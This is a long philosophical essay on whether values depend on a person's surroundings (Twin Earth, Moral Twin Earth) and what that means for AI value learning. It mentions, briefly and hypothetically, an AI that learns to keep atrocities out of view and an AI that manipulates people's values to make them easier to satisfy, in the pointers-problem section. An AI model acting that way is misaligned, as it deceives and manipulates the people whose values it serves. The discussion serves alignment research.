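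### Two senses of "water"

Some experimental evidence supports Woodling's claim that people sometimes think of water as a clear, drinkable liquid and sometimes as a substance with a hidden structure. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online and gave each of them one story, about water, gold or tigers. In half the conditions, the story described something on Twin Earth that looked and behaved like the familiar kind but had a different underlying nature. In the others, it looked different as well. People then chose one of three statements. For water, these were that the Twin Earth liquid is water, that it isn't, or that it is water in one sense but in another sense is not truly water at all.

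The researchers analysed the answers of the 391 people who passed two comprehension checks. When the liquid seemed just like water, 54 per cent chose the two-sense statement, 25 per cent said it was not water, and 21 per cent said it was. The two-sense statement was also the most popular choice for gold (68 per cent) and tigers (42 per cent).

When the liquid neither looked like water nor had its structure, only 15 per cent chose the two-sense statement, and 81 per cent said simply that the liquid was not water. This suggests that people didn't choose the statement just because they were unsure and it was long and conciliatory. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the statement separately on a scale from 1 to 7. When the appearances matched, average agreement was 4.73 that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind and 4.39 that there is a sense in which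 it doesn't. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4.

Tobia and colleagues suggest that context determines which sense people use. They predicted that people would go by the underlying structure when a chemist asks for a sample of water, and by appearances when a mother tells her child not to play in the water. If this is right, "I want water" could express either of two desires. The thirsty Oscar and his twin would both want a clear, drinkable liquid, while two chemists saying the same words in their laboratories would want different substances. This fits the distinction between wanting something for what it does and wanting a kind. However, the participants classified liquids and did not judge what would satisfy a desire. The results also offer externalists some support, since they suggest that many people recognise a sense of "water" that excludes XYZ.

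### Whom "Gödel" refers to

Externalists also rely on a view about names that Kripke defended in the 1970s. On this view, a name refers to the person at the start of the chain of speakers who passed it on, even if everything people believe about that person is false. On the rival *descriptivist* view, a name refers to whoever best fits the description that speakers associate with it.

Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, tested one of Kripke's examples on 31 Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. In the story, the only thing John has heard about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem. In fact a man called Schmidt proved it, and Gödel stole the manuscript. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who took the credit? Each student answered this question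 and a similar one, scoring one point for each answer that agreed with Kripke. The Western students averaged 1.13 out of 2 and the Chinese students 0.63. The groups did not differ significantly on a second type of story, about a legend that had lost all resemblance to the person who inspired it.

Later attempts to repeat the result have been mixed. FORRT, which records replications, lists one failure and one mixed outcome in its *Semantics, cross-cultural style*. *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) comb

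ined 13 studies with 4,691 participants. In Gödel stories that kept to the original design, about 55 per cent of Westerners' answers agreed with Kripke, against about 36 per cent of East Asians'. The difference is real on average, but results vary so much between studies that a single replication could easily fail. The disagreement among Westerners is at least as striking as the difference between the groups, since nearly half of their answers went against a verdict that most philosophers had thought obvious.

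In *The Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt and Porot (2018) object that such surveys test what people say about reference, when experimenters should study how people use names. When they tested usage, their results counted decisively against traditional descriptivist theories. If so, Kripke may have been right about names even though many people's survey answers differ from his.

None of this directly shows what people care about. Suppose John admires whoever proved the theorem and says he wants to lay flowers on Gödel's grave. Kripke's view implies that John's words refer to the grave of Gödel, who in the example stole the proof from Schmidt. If John learned the truth, he would probably take the flowers to Schmidt's grave and say that was what he had really wanted. Gödel's niece might use the same words, learn the same facts, and still go to her uncle's grave. The name refers to the same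 man for both, but only the niece is attached to the man himself. Even with a complete and correct theory of reference, we would still have to find out which kind of desire each of them has.

Mallon, Machery and colleagues go further in *Against Arguments from Reference*. They argue that philosophers should stop drawing conclusions about other subjects from theories of reference, because those theories rest largely on intuitions, which vary between cultures and between people in the same culture. The step from "Oscar's word 'water' refers only to H₂O" to "Oscar wants only H₂O" looks like an argument of this type. Burge's case for externalism is less vulnerable to this objection, because he also appeals to how people respond to correction and to what concepts they could have acquired.

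### Why intuitions can't settle what content is

Some people's intuitions may be right even if intuitions vary. Philosophers have thought about these cases for longer than students filling in a questionnaire, so they may be better judges. But they may also have absorbed the theories they are supposed to be testing. Woodling cites Machery's finding that philosophers of language tend to share Kripke's intuitions, while sociolinguists tend to have more descriptivist ones. Machery thinks people's theoretical commitments bias their judgements.

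A deeper difficulty would remain even if everyone responded the same way. The experiments show what people would call "water", whom they take John to be talking about, and which toys they would refuse to exchange. Philosophers introduce content to explain such facts, and the same facts can support more than one explanation. If every parent in the world refused a duplicate, externalists and internalists would agree about every refusal but explain it differently. Externalists would say that each parent's desire has a particular child in its content. Internalists would say that the parents share the content "my child is safe", and that their circumstances determine which child that is.

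The choice between these explanations depends on what content is for. If we use it to explain why people act as they do, there is a good case for the internalist's description, because the two mothers run down to the harbour in exactly the same way. But to say what would fulfil each mother's desire, we need to know which girl is hers, and we can't learn that from the mothers' brains alone. Anyone who wants to give people what they value needs this second kind of information, whether or not they call it content.

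## Whether words such as good and just follow their surroundings

People often use evaluative words to say what they value. A judge wants her rulings to be just, and a father wants his son to become a good man. If "just" works like "water", the judge and her duplicate on another planet could want different things, because the word would refer to a different property on each planet. But the Twin Earth thought experiment was about a liquid, and it isn't obvious that justice has a hidden structure as a liquid does.

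### Why "good" might work like "water"

In 1903 the British philosopher G. E. Moore argued that nobody can define "good". Suppose someone defines it as "what we want to want". We can still sensibly ask whether what we want to want is good, and understanding the words doesn't give us the answer. Moore thought the same was true of any definition, and concluded that "good" refers to a property that science can't study.

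Sayre-McCord (1997) explains in *'Good' On Twin Earth* how Putnam and Kripke's work weakened this argument. Someone who understands the words can also sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. So "good" might refer to an ordinary natural property that no definition reveals, and we might have to discover that property as chemists discovered the structure of water.

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed this idea in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). On his causal theory, a word refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These processes include reliable ways of recognising clear cases, teaching that passes on roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts. Boyd says that a property connected to a word in this way regulates the word's use.

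Boyd suggested that a cluster of things that satisfy human needs regulates our use of "good". The cluster includes friendship, control over one's own life, and the enjoyment of art. These goods tend to support one another, and social arrangements such as democracy and access to education help keep them together. On this view, an act or policy is good to the extent that it promotes the goods or those arrangements. Boyd thought "healthy" was similar because it covers many conditions that usually occur together, and medical research can correct us about who is healthy.

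An attraction of the theory is that people with very different moral views can still be talking about the same thing. Biologists before Darwin believed that God had designed plants and animals, but they still learned a great deal about them. Boyd thought that people could likewise learn about human goods while being wrong about where morality comes from.

On this theory, what "good" refers to also depends on a community's history with the things around it. In terms of u = t(E), a speaker supplies a rule such as "whatever property regulates our use of 'good'", and the environment supplies the property. Boyd's account assumed a single cluster for human beings generally, but he also considered the more pessimistic possibility that human goods might fit together in two or more stable ways, each of which neglects some of them. Communities would then raise their members to feel most strongly the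 needs that the local arrangement satisfies, and we would have to distinguish two senses of our moral words.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons objected that moral words don't behave as this theory predicts. Their thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, goes as follows:

1. People on a distant planet use a word "right" much as we do. They apply it to acts and institutions, give it great weight in deciding what to do, and usually act on their judgements about it.
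2. A different property regulates the word on each planet. On Earth, let us suppose, it is producing the most happiness overall, and on the other planet it is following rules that everyone could follow.
3. According to the causal theory, "right" therefore refers to one property here and to another there.
4. An Earthling says that it would be right to kill one innocent person to save five, and a visitor from the other planet says that it would not be right. If the theory is true, both can be correct, because they are talking about different properties.
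5. But they seem to disagree about whether to kill the innocent person.

Horgan and Timmons conclude that "right" doesn't refer to whatever property regulates its use. If an Earthling and a Twin Earthling argue about whether a lake contains water, and a chemist explains that they use the word for different liquids, they have nothing left to argue about. But explaining what regulates the word "right" on each planet wouldn't end the argument about the killing.

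Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, tell a similar story about Martians who would reach a different moral theory from ours even if both species reasoned as well as possible. They think humans and Martians who met would translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. In their view, the causal theory builds human standards into the meaning of moral words, much as someone might mistakenly define "pain" in terms of the human brain and conclude that Martians can't feel any.

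They add that the problem may already exist on Earth. Putnam once described a colleague who thought all government spending on welfare was morally wrong. Horgan and Timmons identify the colleague as Robert Nozick. Putnam disagreed with him, though both men had thought hard about the question. If different properties regulated the two men's use of "wrong", the causal theory would imply that they had been talking past each other. Boyd can reasonably answer that his theory is about how a whole community uses a word, and that Putnam and Nozick belonged to the same one, but this answer doesn't help with the Martians.

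The people on the two planets apply "right" to different acts, so their brains don't match. The brain-scan question requires two people whose brains do, such as Dora and her duplicate, who grew up on the other planet. Both care about doing what is right, but neither has ever considered whether to kill one person to save five. On the causal theory, the two women care about different things, and killing the innocent person would go against only the duplicate's values. If Horgan and Timmons are right, the women care about the same thing, and the people of at most one planet have a correct view of what it requires.

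### The same argument inside one person

In *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, Hambly (2024) removes the disagreement from the story. Someone moves Simon from Earth to a planet where "ought" plays the same part in advice, criticism and deciding what to do, but where a different property regulates its use. Simon joins in the local moral life. On the causal theory, he eventually acquires a second concept that he also expresses with "ought", without knowing that he has two. He uses the old concept when he remembers Earth and the new one when he thinks about his neighbours.

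Suppose Simon thinks that his neighbour James did what he ought to do yesterday. He remembers that John, back on Earth, once did what he ought to do. He infers that each man has done what he ought to do at least once. If the causal theory is right, the inference is a mistake, because "ought" changes its meaning between the two premises. Hambly finds it highly plausible that Simon has made no mistake, and concludes that the theory is wrong about "ought".

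Oscar's reasoning about the lake and the tap in the slow switching case has the same form, so we might wonder whether the argument also refutes externalism about "water". Hambly thinks it is less clear that such a traveller reasons correctly about water. A person seems to need to know which planet he comes from to learn what his word "water" refers to, but not to learn what he ought to do. Also, if "ought" referred to whatever property our ancestors were in contact with when they introduced the word, they couldn't have been wrong at first about what they ought to do, yet it is easy to believe that they were.

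A critic could say that Simon, unlike Oscar, would notice that people around him use the word differently. Hambly replies that Simon could still adopt the local usage, since people's moral views often shift towards those of their community. He also might not realise that he had acquired a second concept. When people disagree with us about what one ought to do, we don't usually conclude that they mean something else by "ought".

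This version matters for anyone whose surroundings change. Suppose Noor grew up believing that a daughter ought to let her father choose her husband. She emigrates at twenty, and at fifty she thinks, "I used to believe that I ought to obey him about this, and I was wrong." If "ought" had changed its meaning for her, her younger self's belief might have been true, and the older Noor would be rejecting a different claim. And if she had promised her younger self always to do what she ought, she could keep that promise only by accident, because "ought" in the promise would not mean what she means by it now. If Hambly is right, we can say that Noor changed her mind about one question, which seems true.

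The argument does not establish whether Noor's new country caused her to abandon her old belief. If it did, her brain changed too, whereas what "ought" refers to might change without her noticing and without any change in her brain.

Neil Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* had already described people who keep their moral beliefs while recognising that these beliefs don't match the facts that supposedly fix their content. This seems natural. If a scientist told Dora that producing the most happiness was the property that regulated "right" in her community, she could accept the finding and still think it would not be right to kill one person to save five.

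### Do the two planets really disagree?

Defenders of the causal theory can deny that the people on the two planets disagree. David Merli argues in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) that the story leaves out too much and loses its force once we fill in the details. According to *Moore on Twin Earth*, the people on the other planet either agree with us after all or aren't making moral judgements, depending on why they differ from us. Michael Rubin defends Horgan and Timmons against such replies in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*.

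J. L. Dowell objects to relying on the intuition at all. Hambly reports her view that speaking English well doesn't make someone a good judge of which words in an imaginary language mean the same as ours. This objection has some force, especially given how much people's intuitions about "Gödel" vary. It has less force against Hambly's argument, which relies on a judgement about whether one man's inference is valid, not about whether two speakers disagree.

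In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Pekka Väyrynen argues that Boyd's theory never had the problem. Boyd requires people's beliefs about what is "good" to tend towards the truth about goodness, so we should ask whether the two communities' views would converge if both went on reasoning well. If they would, the same property probably regulates both words, and the theory implies that the communities disagree now. If they never would, at least one community is failing to approach the truth about goodness, and not because of bias or bad luck. Väyrynen thinks it is then no longer clear that both words refer to the same thing.

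This is a good defence of Boyd's theory, but it makes it very hard to know what anyone means by "good". Whether Dora and her duplicate want the same thing would depend on where their communities' moral thinking would eventually lead. We could not learn that just from a brain scan or a record of how people use the word today.

Another reply accepts that people on the two planets disagree but denies that their words have the same content. If one hiker says "Let's go on" and another says "Let's turn back", they disagree, though neither has said anything true or false. Similarly, the Earthling and the visitor may disagree about what to do even if their sentences about what is "right" are both true. Merli suggests combining the causal theory with the view that the last "ought" before a person acts expresses a practical attitude like the hikers'. Other philosophers have suggested that the two sides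 are arguing about which concept to use.

These suggestions explain the argument about the killing quite well. But as Hambly points out, they can't explain Simon's inference, because Simon isn't disagreeing with anyone, including his former self.

Some philosophers keep the causal theory but add that words refer more readily to properties that are more "elite", meaning that they mark real divisions in nature. If there is one highly elite property near both planets' use of "ought", both words could refer to it, and Simon would have made no mistake. Hambly mainly replies that no account of eliteness seems to give the causal theory what it needs. On one account, a property is more elite if we can define it more briefly in the language of physics, but it is not credible that what we ought to do depends on the length of a definition. On another, elite properties explain things, as injustice may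 explain why a society is unstable. But two different standards of justice could each explain instability equally well on its own planet.

Hambly also considers the view that the elite property is the one that appears in the best moral theory. This seems to solve the problem, but it gives up most of what was distinctive about the causal theory. Sayre-McCord accepts a view of this kind. He thinks moral words refer to kinds of thing, as "water" does, but that moral theory determines what belongs to a moral kind, just as chemistry determines what counts as water. Two acts might have little in common scientifically and still both be just.

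### Meaning from the part a word plays

If causes don't fix what "ought" means, perhaps its use in thinking does. Logicians often explain "and" in this way. Knowing what "and" means is little more than being ready to make inferences such as "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet". *Conceptual role* accounts extend this to other words. Ralph Wedgwood argues in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) that a moral word gets its meaning from its role in practical reasoning. For example, if Noor is rational and concludes that she ought to apologise to her father, she is committed to planning to do so. Someone who used "ought" without any such connection to planning would not mean what we mean by it.

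This account explains why we would translate the other planet's word as "ought" even though a different property lies behind it, and why Simon's inference is valid. On this account, internally identical people also share the word's meaning, since that meaning consists of how a person moves from judgements to plans.

Wedgwood holds that the role also determines which property, if any, the word stands for. Roughly, "ought" would refer to whatever makes it correct to plan as the role requires. This property doesn't have to be in anyone's head. A reader of Dora's brain could discover that she intends to do what she ought, and still not know which acts those are. The reader of Oscar's brain lacks information about the local lakes, but the reader of Dora's may instead lack an answer to a question in ethics that is the same on every planet.

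Chappell (2016), in *The 2-D Argument Against Metaethical Naturalism*, argues that what counts as right, unlike what counts as water, does not depend on which world we take to be actual. If killing one person to save five would be wrong in a world where producing the most happiness regulates everyone's use of "right", it doesn't stop being wrong when we learn that this world is our own. If we redid the earlier table for "I want water" with "I want to do what is right", every row would be the same. So t(E) would be the same utility function for every environment, though we might be unable to work out what it is.

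The environment could still matter in two ways. Someone might use "right" deferentially, to mean whatever the neighbours call right. Or what makes a plan correct might depend on how people live, as it would if Boyd's pessimistic possibility were true. The same role might then pick out a different property in each community.

Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, doubts that a role inside the head can pick out a property in the world in the way Wedgwood needs. He agrees that the role distinguishes moral concepts from others, and thinks it must include connections to motivation. But he thinks this leads to a form of *non-cognitivism*, on which judging that murder is wrong is more like having a desire about murder than having a belief. If he is right, "wrong" doesn't refer to a property in the world, though the content of "murder" might still depend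 on the surroundings.

Settling what "ought" refers to may also be less useful than it sounds. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, grants that there are facts about what we ought to do and that we know many of them. He then imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about both planets' words. She knows that she ought to kill the one person and that she "twin-ought" not to. She still has to decide which to go by, and telling her that her own word happens to refer to the first wouldn't help.

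Someone might reply that a person who knows she ought to do something has no question left about what to do. Clarke-Doane responds that if this knowledge settles the matter, it does so because she has made a practical commitment, not because she has learned another fact. Whether or not he is right, his example of the visitor shows that a person's commitment matters separately from what her words refer to. If Dora learned that "right" referred to producing the most happiness, and she recoiled from acting on it, we would have some reason to doubt that this was what she had cared about.

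### Courage, cruelty and privacy

The British philosopher Bernard Williams used the word *thick* for concepts such as courage and cruelty, which we use to describe and evaluate at the same time. When we call a firefighter courageous, we praise her and also say that she faced danger. "Right" and "ought" are *thin* by comparison, because they convey very little about what an act is like.

John McDowell argued that we often can't separate the description in a thick concept from the evaluation. If we could, the description might depend on the surroundings, as "arthritis" does, while the evaluation stayed the same. But someone who had learned a purely descriptive rule about facing danger wouldn't know whether a burglar who climbs a high roof is courageous or only reckless, because the answer depends on why courage is worth admiring. People learn this largely by watching what their community admires,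 so we might expect thick concepts to depend on surroundings more than thin ones do.

Privacy is a useful example because institutions strongly influence what people consider private. Suppose Vera lives in a country which, like Norway, lets people look up what their neighbours earn. People there think of letters, medical records and family life as private, but not incomes. Vera's duplicate lives in a country where the tax office keeps incomes secret, and where people would call printing someone's salary in a newspaper an invasion of privacy. Both women are nineteen and care about privacy for its own sake, but neither has wondered whether incomes are private. Then somebody publishes what each woman earned in her first job.

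We could treat "privacy" as Burge treats "arthritis", so that each woman has her community's concept. Publishing the salary would then go against the duplicate's values but not Vera's, even though their brains matched until publication. This is content externalism about a value that many people hold.

An internalist can reply that both women want the same thing, perhaps to keep personal information from people who have no business knowing it. The institutions then affect only what satisfies this desire. In Vera's country, everyone's income is on the register, and people use it to check whether their employers pay them fairly. In the other country, people publish someone's salary only to embarrass them, so the duplicate has a complaint and Vera doesn't.

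It is also possible that one of the countries is mistaken. Vera might come to believe that the register has been invading everyone's privacy for a century, though nobody has ever called it that. Her neighbours could disagree, but they couldn't refute her by pointing out how people use the word. Burge's patient, by contrast, had no good answer when his doctor told him what "arthritis" means. Because "privacy" is partly evaluative, people have grounds for criticising how their community uses the word.

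Even so, Vera would have to argue from cases that her neighbours already accept. She might say that a person's income reveals as much about them as their medical records do. Her community's practice gave her these cases, and if she had grown up where medical records were public too, she would have needed different ones. So social practice seems to determine much of what "privacy" covers, but not to settle it conclusively.

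Hambly's test gives a less certain result here than it did for "ought". Suppose Vera moves to the other country at thirty and says, "I had privacy at home, and I have it here." If she means that in both places people kept out of what was none of their business, her word hasn't changed its meaning. If she means that each country protected the matters it counts as private, she is talking about two different lists. Vera may never have needed to decide which of these she cares about, because at home they amounted to the same thing.

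## What can be learned about values from the person alone

Vera and her duplicate would produce identical brain scans, and so would the two women who care about being vegetarians but live in countries that use the word differently. If externalists are right about even one of these pairs, no study of the person alone could reveal some facts about what people value.

### Seventy to thirty

Suppose a value learner is about to receive a scan of one of the two vegetarians. It starts with a 70 per cent probability that she comes from the country where the word rules out fish. By Bayes' rule, it should multiply its starting odds by the *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of getting this scan if she comes from that country, divided by the probability of getting it if she comes from the other. The two women share every internal fact, so either of them would produce exactly this scan, and the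 ratio is 1:

(70 / 30) × 1 = 70 / 30

The learner has made no progress. A finer scan wouldn't help, and neither would asking her questions, because her duplicate would give the same answers. We could tell her how people at home use the word and then ask her about trout, but we would first have to know which country is her home.

Evidence about her surroundings does help. Suppose the learner gets a menu from her old school canteen that lists trout as a vegetarian dish, and that 90 per cent of canteens would do this in the country that allows fish, and 10 per cent in the other country, by mistake. The odds that she comes from the other country rather than the one that allows fish become 70 × 0.1 to 30 × 0.9, or 7 to 27. The probability that eating trout is compatible with what she values therefore rises to about 79 per cent.

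The evidence has to come from the right place and time. If slow switching can change what Oscar wants, the learner needs evidence of where he has been and for how long, as well as what is in the nearest lake.

A scan of a real person is rarely this uninformative. A woman's brain contains her language, her memories of street names, and perhaps a memory of that menu. A learner that already knew a lot about the world could use these to work out where she grew up, and so what her neighbours mean by "vegetarian". But the scan is then a clue to her surroundings, useful only to a learner that has other information about them.

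The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a related point about behaviour in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. Suppose someone proposes that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could change how probable this theory is relative to Einstein's. This is harmless in physics, because we could use either theory to make predictions. But if two accounts of a person's preferences predict the same behaviour, an AI that maximised one could produce a very different world from an AI that maximised the other. Evidence could help more in the vegetarian's case, because the two hypotheses about her predict the same brain but different canteens.

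### A thermostat and its wiring

June Ku has designed a formal procedure for working out a person's values from a model of their brain. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), a commenter asked Ku to consider a thermostat in which a metal spring opens and closes a switch. We can't tell what the thermostat's goal is without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. The commenter thought human desires are similar, because their role includes their effects on the world outside the skull.

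Ku gave an internalist answer, on which the simplest systems represent only their own sensory states. A person can think about external things because they reason in a more complicated way, which we explain best by attributing to them thoughts about "the cause of this and that sensory state". What such a thought refers to depends on the world, but the rule that determines the reference doesn't. This is close to Chalmers's account of narrow content, and it seems a fair answer to the thermostat example, because a spring has almost no internal structure for a goal to depend on, while a brain has a great deal.

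Even so, as *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* explains, Ku's procedure needs a complete causal model of the world as well as models of the brains in it. It first works out which decision procedure each brain implements, then translates the resulting values into the events in the world that the person's concepts refer to.

### The pointers problem

Suppose the learner has the menu, the lake samples and everything else an externalist could ask for. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a difficulty that would remain. It models a person as an ideal agent whose beliefs form a network of variables, X, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has a utility function u(X), and it chooses the action A with the highest expected utility:

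E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here "do(A)" means that the agent makes A happen, rather than merely learning that A has happened. Real people don't fit this idealisation, but it is useful because it rules out irrationality as a cause of the problems that follow.

Most of the variables in X are *latent*, meaning that the agent never observes them directly and has to infer them. For example, we infer from the light reaching our eyes that there are trees, cars and other people. Our values mostly depend on these latent variables. Ilse wants her friends to be happy, not just to smile, since people can smile when they are unhappy. She may also hope that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a good life, though she will never find out.

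To choose well, the agent only needs to know how u changes with the things its actions affect, so it doesn't have to calculate the value of every variable. Ilse can therefore value the happiness of people she will never meet or even think about. But if nothing she does affects them, we can't learn from her choices how much she cares.

Wentworth's main example is an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The person would much prefer a world without it, but probably won't notice it in the pictures. In other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI could conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It would then have learned what raises the person's *estimate*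 of a world, although the person cares about the world itself.

We might try to fix this by having the AI describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. That would work for someone with unlimited time and a perfectly accurate picture of the world. But real people can't foresee most of what an AI's actions would lead to, and some actions might not fit into their picture of the world at all. Genetic engineering, for example, might have made no sense to people before modern science.

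If an AI should satisfy a person's values as they apply to the real world, it isn't clear what it should do when a value concerns something that doesn't exist. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy, not merely want to believe that ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, this value doesn't apply to anything in the real world.

The AI therefore has two unsatisfactory options. If it uses the person's model of the world, it inherits the person's mistakes and will often predict badly. If it uses its own, better model, the variables that the person's values depend on may not appear in it. To avoid both problems, the AI needs to know which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in the person's model. Wentworth calls finding this correspondence the pointers problem.

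### How this differs from externalism

Externalism holds that two people with identical brains could value different things. The pointers problem arises even for one person in one world, whether or not externalism is true. If internalists are right and a learner reads a man's whole model and utility function from his brain, it still has to find out which arrangements of atoms count as what he thinks of as trees. If externalists are right and the learner also knows every atom in his surroundings, it still has to find out which parts of those surroundings his concept of a tree is about.

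Many externalists think that a concept is about whatever has normally caused people to use it, which offers some help with this. The theory gives the right answer for "tree". But creaking floorboards may be what normally causes people to talk about ghosts, and the theory would then wrongly imply that people who care about the happiness of ghosts care about the happiness of floorboards.

Abram Demski wrote a follow-up in 2021, which is also called *The Pointers Problem*, because people were using the name for several related problems. Demski distinguishes five:

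- *Amplified values.* People can't evaluate whole worlds, so we need to say what it would mean to evaluate them better by a person's own standards.
- *Compressed pointers.* Nobody can write out all of human values for an AI, so we need a short instruction that makes it learn them in the right way.
- *Identifiability.* Many different sets of values fit the same data.
- *Ontology mismatch.* The AI's model may not contain the things that people care about.
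- *Manipulation.* An AI that aims to satisfy people's values has a reason to change them into values that are easier to satisfy.

Demski takes Goodhart's law to imply that an approximation to someone's values is almost never good enough once a powerful system optimises for it. All five problems would exist even if every value depended only on what is in the head. Externalism would make the identifiability problem worse, because data about the person could never rule out some rival hypotheses.

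Wentworth's post is mostly about ontology mismatch, which Demski illustrates with depression. People talk about depression as if it were one hidden condition that causes the symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people couldn't grasp this second view, and an AI understood every symptom and every link between them but had no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't try to convince people that it has cured depression, but it also shouldn't adopt their cruder model, because it would then treat them less effectively.

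Demski proposes that the AI should track what people care about using models that meet people's own criteria for accuracy. This can favour the AI's judgement over theirs. If a psychiatrist had won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression that led to better treatments, most people would trust the psychiatrist's opinion of how depressed someone was over their own. The proposal resembles Putnam's division of linguistic labour, in which people rely on experts to tell elms from beeches, except that the expert would be an AI.

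The proposal has trouble when people have no settled view about what would count as the right answer. In Demski's version of the ghost example, a whole community bases its honesty, diligence and family duties on pleasing the ghosts of its ancestors. If its members learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep all, some or none of these values. They might not trust their own first reaction, so an AI that only predicted that reaction would not have learned what they value.

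Wentworth has since worked on *natural latents*, a mathematical account of when different minds should arrive at the same concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) examines when a concept "binds to" reality, meaning that it maps to reality reliably and consistently, in a way that helps whoever holds it make predictions. According to the paper, work so far relies on examples like dogs, trees and volumes of gas, and very rarely covers friendship, loyalty or goodness, which matter more for human values. It proposes a wider set of test cases, including monogamy, consciousness, dogs in general and one beloved dog called Fido.

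Fido is a useful example to include, because predictive power seems to work less well as a test for concepts of individuals than for concepts of kinds. Maria's concept of Lena would predict the behavior of Lena's duplicate equally well, but it is a concept of Lena. A theory that matches concepts to the world by their predictive power alone would have to add something about history to distinguish Lena from her duplicate.

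### Strawberries as people see them

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner thinks that a value learner can't model a person separately from their surroundings. *The Artificial Intentional Stance* uses the example of someone who wants to eat a strawberry. A designer might let an AI model the world in whatever way gives the best predictions, perhaps with particle physics, and then add a rule that treats this person as an agent with desires. Steiner argues that this wouldn't work, because the person doesn't want any particular arrangement of particles. "Eat" and "strawberry" belong to the same everyday way of describing the world as "want". The AI therefore has to model the whole world in terms of what people can do with the things in it.

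*The AI is the model* makes the same argument about wanting to go to the gym, and sums it up as "abstraction is contagious". Steiner borrows the biologist Jakob Johann von Uexküll's term *umwelt* for the world as a particular creature perceives it. A person's umwelt includes gyms, while a tick's consists largely of things to climb and warm mammals, which it detects by smell and temperature.

This claim is about the surroundings as the person conceives of them, so it isn't externalism, even though it says that we can't understand a person without understanding their surroundings. Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same umwelt, in which the taps run with a clear liquid they both call "water". A learner that modelled this umwelt perfectly would understand much better what each man was trying to do when he went to the kitchen, but it still would not know which liquid he meant.

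Steiner had earlier hoped that designers could add the ability to work out what someone is referring to as a separate skill in a value learner. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, explains why this failed. Some concepts are easy to convey because the listener nearly has them already. With gestures and broken Latin, we could get an ancient Roman to sort horses from other things. It would take far longer to convey potassium-40, although it is physically much simpler than a horse. So an AI would need to find the same concepts obvious as people do.

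But even an AI like this could learn the wrong thing from examples. If people show it examples of strawberries, the hypothesis that fits best is "things that people would give as examples of strawberries", which includes any plastic strawberry good enough to fool them, even though they meant only real ones. One remedy is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the AI treats its data as messages from someone who knows the goal and is trying to convey it. The AI can then infer what the person is trying to point out, rather than only what fits the examples.

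For this to work, the designers have to tell the AI who is giving the examples. The examples reach it through a causal process that includes a person, a keyboard, a company and much else, and it could treat any part of that process as its partner. Picking out the person is itself an act of reference, so we can't use the method to explain reference to the AI in the first place. Defenders of the extended mind would add that where the person ends isn't obvious. If Otto is giving the examples, they would want the AI to count his notebook as part of its partner.

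### Values and mistakes

Even a learner that knew the person's surroundings, and had matched the person's concepts to them, could fail to learn what the person values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a learner that knows the environment perfectly and can predict everything a person would do in it. The person's *policy*, π, is what they do in each situation. The learner tries to explain π with a *reward function* R, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An explanation fits if p(R) = π.

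Every possible reward function fits. Whichever R we choose, we can pair it with a planner that produces π regardless of what the person values. Three very simple explanations always fit as well:

1. The person values nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
2. The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do.
3. The person is perfectly irrational, hates doing exactly what they do, and always chooses what they like least.

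The same behavior can also come from the opposite values. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Suppose Ilse spends her weekends clearing rubbish from the river. She could want it clean and be fairly good at getting what she wants, or she could want it filthy and reliably do the opposite of what would help.

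Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose between these explanations by preferring the simplest, as scientists usually do. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program, so the two explanations of Ilse's weekends are about equally simple. The three degenerate explanations are close to the simplest possible, because they contain little besides the policy.

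The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to describe each bias precisely. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally for this part of their case, but the reversed signs cause serious trouble even without it.

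They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone. This gap is separate from the one that externalists describe. We can learn from a canteen menu which country's concept a woman has, but no evidence about her behaviour and surroundings can rule out that she is a fish-lover who always chooses the opposite of what she wants.

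Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* argues that looking inside the brain isn't enough to tell us which parts are the values and which are the planner, even if they are in different places. Suppose we have a complete diagram of an agent's modules and the connections between them, but no labels. In Armstrong's example, we could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram's structure. To choose between the labels, we have to add assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting are signs of anger.

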